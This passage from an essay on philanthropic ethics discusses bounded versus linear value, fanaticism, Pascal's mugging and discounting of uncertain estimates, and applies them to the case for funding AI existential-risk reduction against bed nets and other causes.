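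If the value of extra years has a ceiling, people become timid at a definite point. Suppose n further years are worth n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A person with these values accepts five trades and then has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They refuse the sixth, even if the devil offers a trillion trillion years, because it would multiply their chance by 0.999. The 100,000 years are already worth 0.999001, and 0.999 times the value of any longer life is less than 0.999.

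That may seem sensible for one person's lifespan. It is harder to accept for the number of people saved, and Beckstead and Thomas draw out some strange results. Suppose a coin toss decides between a very long happy life and a short period of misery:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

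If the value of 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years. The chance of heads is 50%, so nobody can dismiss this case as a long shot.

A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes the value of good deeds depend on distant events. If enough wonderful lives have already existed in remote galaxies, the world is close to its ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. A ceiling can even make a long shot the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that past generations faked the records to hide a terrible history. The inhabitants can choose an option that gives everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are true, or one that gives a few people a similar benefit only if the records are false.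 If the records are true, the world is already near its ceiling and benefiting everyone adds very little value, so the second option may rank higher.

One could instead ignore any probability below some threshold. But almost any outcome has a tiny probability if described in enough detail, so it is unclear what to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. The revised rule still implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

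Yudkowsky had already made the devil's bargain harder to refuse in *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009). It starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years. Paying a penny lowers the chance to 79.99992% but raises the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years. Even someone whose utility is the logarithm of their lifespan should accept, since the logarithm rises from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). After about 2.3 billion such trades, the chance of survival is 1 in 10^1000. Yudkowsky thought the dust specks had an obvious answer, but wrote that this dilemma "actually confuses me". One commenter suggested that he had learned about scope insensitivity and "jumped to the opposite conclusion", that life should not be discounted at all, when the truth might lie somewhere between.

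### Accepting fanaticism

A few philosophers think we should accept the long shots. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, considers a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. He argues that even people who reject expected value theory have good reason to prefer the research.

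One of his arguments resembles the devil's series of trades. Another, which builds on an objection of Parfit's, is that people who reject fanaticism may have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before they can choose between two charities today, although neither choice affects those Egyptians. He also argues that such people may have to rank two options one way while knowing that they would reverse the ranking if they learned more, whatever they learned.

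Wilkinson also thinks our intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. This looks like scope insensitivity applied to probabilities. If people can't feel the difference between those rates, their sense that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance is worthless is weak evidence. But an unreliable intuition against pursuing the chance doesn't show that it is worth pursuing.

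Tarsney (2023) is more cautious in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles: that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Deriving even a weak form of fanaticism takes considerably stronger assumptions.

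Fanaticism also has implications that are hard to accept. Anyone who prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to any sure good should also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably spend almost everything they had searching for it, even as their hopes shrank, when they could have built a utopia. I find this at least as hard to accept as the implications of a ceiling on value, and nobody has found a theory that avoids both.

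### A ceiling does not make numbers irrelevant

Even if the mugger and the theorems are good reasons to adopt a ceiling on value, a ceiling doesn't support giving about the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. A bounded value function can keep rising forever, so that more lives are always better, and still be almost straight over the range that matters in practice. For example, if the value of saving n birds is n/(n + 10 billion), it can never exceed 1, yet saving 200,000 birds is worth 99.998 times as much as saving 2,000.

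To fit the survey answers, the ceiling had to be so low that value reached half its maximum at 250 birds. The St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's mugging don't require a ceiling anywhere near that low. The commenter's middle ground therefore exists, but it is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to that of the shoppers in Atlanta.

### Doubting the estimate

People can also refuse the mugger because they don't believe his numbers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticizes donors who make a rough guess at how much good a charity does per dollar and then treat that guess as its expected value. Such donors would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if they guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research saves two lives.

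Karnofsky models his approach on a website that ranks beers. The site adds ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88. The real reviews count for more as they accumulate, and a beer with few of them stays close to average.

The same adjustment works for charities. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (the prior). Someone then estimates the value of a particular action at X, and the estimate has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation s. Weighting each by how precise it is gives an adjusted value of

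X / (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 9.9 if the error is 0.1, to 5 if the error is 1, and to about 0.1 if the error is 10. The mugger's promise is so poorly grounded that Karnofsky sets the error equal to the estimate. An estimate of 1,000 then shrinks to about 0.001, and an estimate of a million shrinks to about a millionth. Beyond a certain point, bigger promises are worth less, which matches Karnofsky's sense that a threat to harm one person deserves more weight than a threat to harm a hundred.

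This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes actions a thousand times better than usual practically impossible. With fatter tails, meaning more probability on extreme values, the estimate shrinks far less. Suppose one action in a thousand comes from a much wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The same estimate of 1,000 then shrinks only to about 0.455, which is some 450 times the earlier result. And if the share of actions worth at least X falls more slowly than 1/X, larger promises can again be worth more, so the mugger can succeed by promising more. The good that charities do may well have fat tails, since a few might do far more good than the rest.

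Karnofsky concedes that the prior is hard to justify. For a charity that treats children for worms, one could start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity, and nobody has reliable figures for these. He therefore doubts that donors can usually make the adjustment with a formula, and relies partly on judgement. But the problem he points to is real. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticizes fixes like his, but it discusses a related problem, which is that people who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to pick one whose value has been overestimated.

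Karnofsky's formula discounts an estimate because the evidence for it is poor, so a donor who uses it can still think that the millionth life matters exactly as much as the first. The discount shrinks as better evidence reduces the error in the estimate, whereas a ceiling on value would remain however good the evidence was.

Doubt of this kind could explain some of the flat survey answers, if people didn't fully believe that their money would prevent the larger losses. But in the Norwegian survey, the estimates that allowed for people's doubts about the oil spill still fell well short of a proportional response, so disbelief is at most part of the explanation.

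### Dividing the money

Some doubts are about ethics itself, and evidence about charities will not settle them. Beckstead and Thomas show that these doubts can lead back to fanaticism. Suppose people are unsure which theory of value is true, so they maximize expected utility, giving some weight to every theory they think possible. If even one of those theories sets no upper limit on value, the weighted sum has no upper limit either, and their choices will be fanatical even if they think that theory is very probably false.

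Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the grantmaker that Karnofsky went on to lead, avoided this by committing substantial sums to each of several broad outlooks it found plausible, such as those that put people alive today, animals or the far future first. It called this practice worldview diversification.

Dividing a budget in proportion to confidence can give very different results from maximizing expected value. Suppose a donor is 10% confident in a view on which one kind of grant does a million times as much good as any other. That grant's expected value is about 100,000 times that of the alternatives, so a donor maximizing expected value would give it the whole budget unless returns fall steeply. A donor who divides the money in proportion to confidence would give it 10%. Falling returns justify some spreading anyway, because the first million dollars in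 a neglected field usually achieves more than the hundredth million. A donor who spreads the money further than that knowingly gives up expected value, because they think no common scale for comparing the views is reliable enough to decide the whole budget. Within each share, the donor can still count every life or every duck equally and spend the money where it saves the most.

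## What the answer changes in the case for reducing AI risk

How value grows with numbers matters most for the far future, where the numbers are largest. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and many think making advanced AI safe is one of the best ways to do that.

### The argument from astronomical stakes

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10^23 people at a time, with 10 billion around each of its roughly 10^13 stars. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore lose more than 10 trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers could run human minds.

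Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk before everything else, including speeding up technology. An existential risk threatens either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying technology by a few decades wastes very little of the possible well-being, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

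Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They expect 10^14 future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, 10^27 if it settles the solar system, and 10^45 if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Greaves and MacAskill think the expected number is at least 10^24, because the largest scenarios dominate any average. They also test their argument with two much lower figures.

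Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard evidence on how much good AI safety spending does. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume 0.1% this century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. Malaria bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

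| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending | Compared with bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 40 million times |
| 10^14 | 100 | 4,000 times |

Every row of the table assumes that value increases linearly with the number of lives. AI safety comes out ahead in all of them, but only because of the guesses about AI. Greaves and MacAskill have better data on asteroids. Finding the remaining large ones would save 300,000 lives per $100 on the highest estimate of future lives, but 0.00003 on the lowest, which is far fewer than bed nets would save for the same money.

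The comparison also concerns the next billion dollars or so of spending. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to such work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments support from a more expansive kind.

### Do people underrate extinction?

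If people care hardly more about 200,000 drowning birds than about 2,000, they may care hardly more about the end of humanity than about a large disaster. Yudkowsky (2008) thinks this happens. He writes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that when a risk grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million, our determination to stop it doesn't grow tenfold. He adds that extinction seems to put people in a different frame of mind, in which those who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He presents this as his own observation, since nobody had yet run experiments on it.

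Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, based their studies on a thought experiment of Parfit's. People ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should choose the last two. The table shows how many did, among 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, each of whom saw one version.

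| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Among people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% chose the second difference in the basic version.

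The majority is right by head count, since 80% of humanity dies in the first step and only 20% in the second, so the basic result shouldn't be read as scope insensitivity. These people left out everyone who would never be born, and a short reminder roughly doubled the share who took the long term into account. For some, leaving out future people may also reflect a moral view. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Someone who thinks it doesn't can take full account of the numbers and still deny that extinction is uniquely bad.

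Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, got a result closer to that of the bird survey. They asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a threat to a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was 9.5%. If these answers reflected a considered view of the stakes, one earlier question should not have roughly halved the median.

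Yet the second group gave preventing extinction no higher priority than the first group did when comparing it with health care, education and other issues. In a separate experiment, a short course in expected value changed neither the threshold nor the priorities. People don't seem to set these priorities by multiplying, so correcting their sense of scope may not change what they want done.

### A future that may be short

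With linear value, future lives swamp everything else. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate implies over 100 trillion future people for each person alive today.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this doesn't follow even if value is linear, because humanity has to survive every later century as well. His *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) starts from a simple model. Suppose each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The future is then worth

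(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = (1 − r)v/r.

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, so the future is now worth

(1 − r + fr)v/r = (1 − r)v/r + fv.

The gain is f, the fraction of this century's risk removed, times v, the value of one century. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one more century, however high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also shortens the future that prevention saves. If the risk is 20% per century and 10 billion people live in each, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion saves 500,000 lives in expectation. That is 0.05 lives per $100, just twice as many as bed nets save.

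The usual reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous period and the risk will fall once it ends. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in every later one, the gain rises to 2,000 times fv. The argument from astronomical stakes therefore depends on humanity becoming very safe fairly soon and staying that way. Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect this.

Longtermists answer that settling other planets would make it harder for one disaster to kill everyone. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that a superintelligent AI in control of civilization could last as long as civilization does, and such an AI might keep other risks low. But then the size of the stakes depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and that forecast is no easier to check than the probability of catastrophe.

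### If value has a ceiling

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, compares two prospects. One is a guaranteed utopia within our solar system, where everyone is free and wonderfully happy. The other is a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across the reachable universe, with extinction otherwise. If value is linear in resources, the second prospect is vastly better, because the reachable universe has about 10^22 stars. If value has a low upper limit, the guaranteed utopia is better, because it already achieves most of the possible value.

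Extinction is still terrible if the value of future lives has a ceiling. Suppose that N future lives are worth N/(N + 100 billion). Then a future on Earth with 10^14 lives is worth 0.999, and a future that fills the Milky Way with 10^36 lives is worth almost exactly 1. Extinction destroys nearly all the value in both cases, while filling the Milky Way adds only 0.001.

This ceiling increases the advantage of AI safety over bed nets. If humanity can expect 10^14 more lives, the total is so near the ceiling that one extra life adds almost nothing. The $1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill consider spending on AI safety then does about 4 million times as much good as bed nets, compared with 4,000 times if value is linear. They also note that risk aversion strengthens their case.

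The effect of the ceiling depends on what it applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if it applies to the whole universe, there are probably so many alien civilizations that humanity's contribution is tiny. Value is then almost linear in that contribution in practice, as it was for the birds under a high ceiling. A ceiling on the difference humanity makes avoids this. But it can mean preferring one prospect even when another is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some.

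Suffering is a harder problem for views that set a low limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another paper from the research group Forethought, argues that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If a future can contain no more than roughly one solar system's worth of good, but up to 10^22 solar systems' worth of bad, even a 1 in 10^22 chance of the worst outcome would outweigh the best one. A view like this would favour extinction. The paper itself concludes that longtermists should work not only on existential risk but also on influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent this century, when AI may lock them in.

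### If claims do not add up

Curran (2025) challenges longtermism from the other direction, by asking how strong a complaint each future person would have if we did nothing for them. The complaints are weak because it is very uncertain whether we can help them. A *Summary* of her working paper stresses that she doesn't discount the value of future lives.

In Greaves and MacAskill's example, spending $1 billion on reducing AI risk gives each future person at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping catastrophe. Someone who will certainly die without treatment has 100,000 times as much at stake. If all claims add up, the slight claims of 10^14 future people easily outweigh that person's claim. On a view like Voorhoeve's, such slight claims may be too weak to count at all. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualism, the kind of theory Scanlon defends,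 is largely incompatible with longtermism.

This reasoning has the same drawback here as in the billion migraines case. A thousand programmes that each cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 would together cut it by one percentage point, yet a society that judged them one at a time might reject them all. The objection is also much weaker when the chances are large. If a treaty could lower the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%, everyone alive would have a strong claim to it, without any need to add different people's claims together.

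### The political criticism

Other critics worry about what people might use the arithmetic to excuse. The philosopher Crary (2023) calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of disasters that could kill huge numbers of people soon but leave humanity's long-run prospects intact. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, fears that a vast enough imagined future could justify almost any harm in the present. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the race to build human-level AI to what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a group of ideologies that includes longtermism and has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They want developers to build narrower systems with well-defined purposes.

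Greaves and MacAskill have a partial answer. They think the far-future benefits are larger than the benefits of helping people today, which they don't consider small. Their main comparison also leaves out options that do net harm in the near future, so their argument doesn't require sacrificing anyone. This answers Crary less well, because money spent on AI safety still can't be spent on bed nets.

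### Counting only people alive today

Most of these disputes matter less if the lives of people now alive are reason enough to act. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance that they all die by 0.01 percentage points saves about 820,000 lives in expectation.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a case of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think that democracies can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

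By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety spending could easily pass a government's cost-benefit test. If every AI catastrophe would kill everyone, spending $1 billion would save about 3,400 of 340 million Americans in expectation, at roughly $294,000 each. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

AI safety faces a stricter test when donors could fund bed nets instead. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the same $1 billion saves 82,000 living people worldwide, at about $12,000 each, which is three times the cost of saving a life with nets. If the probability is 1%, the cost falls to about $1,200, less than with nets. The costs are equal at a probability of about 0.3%, provided that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. For someone who counts only the living, the choice depends on the estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much $1 billion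 reduces that risk, and hardly at all on how value grows with the number of lives saved.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Yudkowsky's case doesn't rely on small probabilities. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he rejected arguments about existential risk that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake. He argued that if something has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, there should be a likelier danger to worry about instead. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Anyone who believes this has enough reason to oppose building one, even if they value 8 billion lives hardly more than 8 million.

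Others think the probability is far lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists, but 0.38% among people with outstanding forecasting records. The lower figure is only just above the probability at which AI safety and bed nets are equal. Both figures predate most of the recent progress in AI.

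The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that all such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events or tested theories to base them on. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, and also confidently low ones. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people who gave odds of a million to one or more were right only 90% of the time.

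Even people who agree on the probability can disagree about how long to wait for safer AI. Bostrom pointed out that someone who counts only existing people must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before new technology can save them. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all other deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million in expectation, so it would justify a delay of about 16 months. On Bostrom's linear calculation, the same cut would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If AI would prevent fewer deaths, people who count only the living should be willing to wait longer than 16 months, but still far less than 10 million years.
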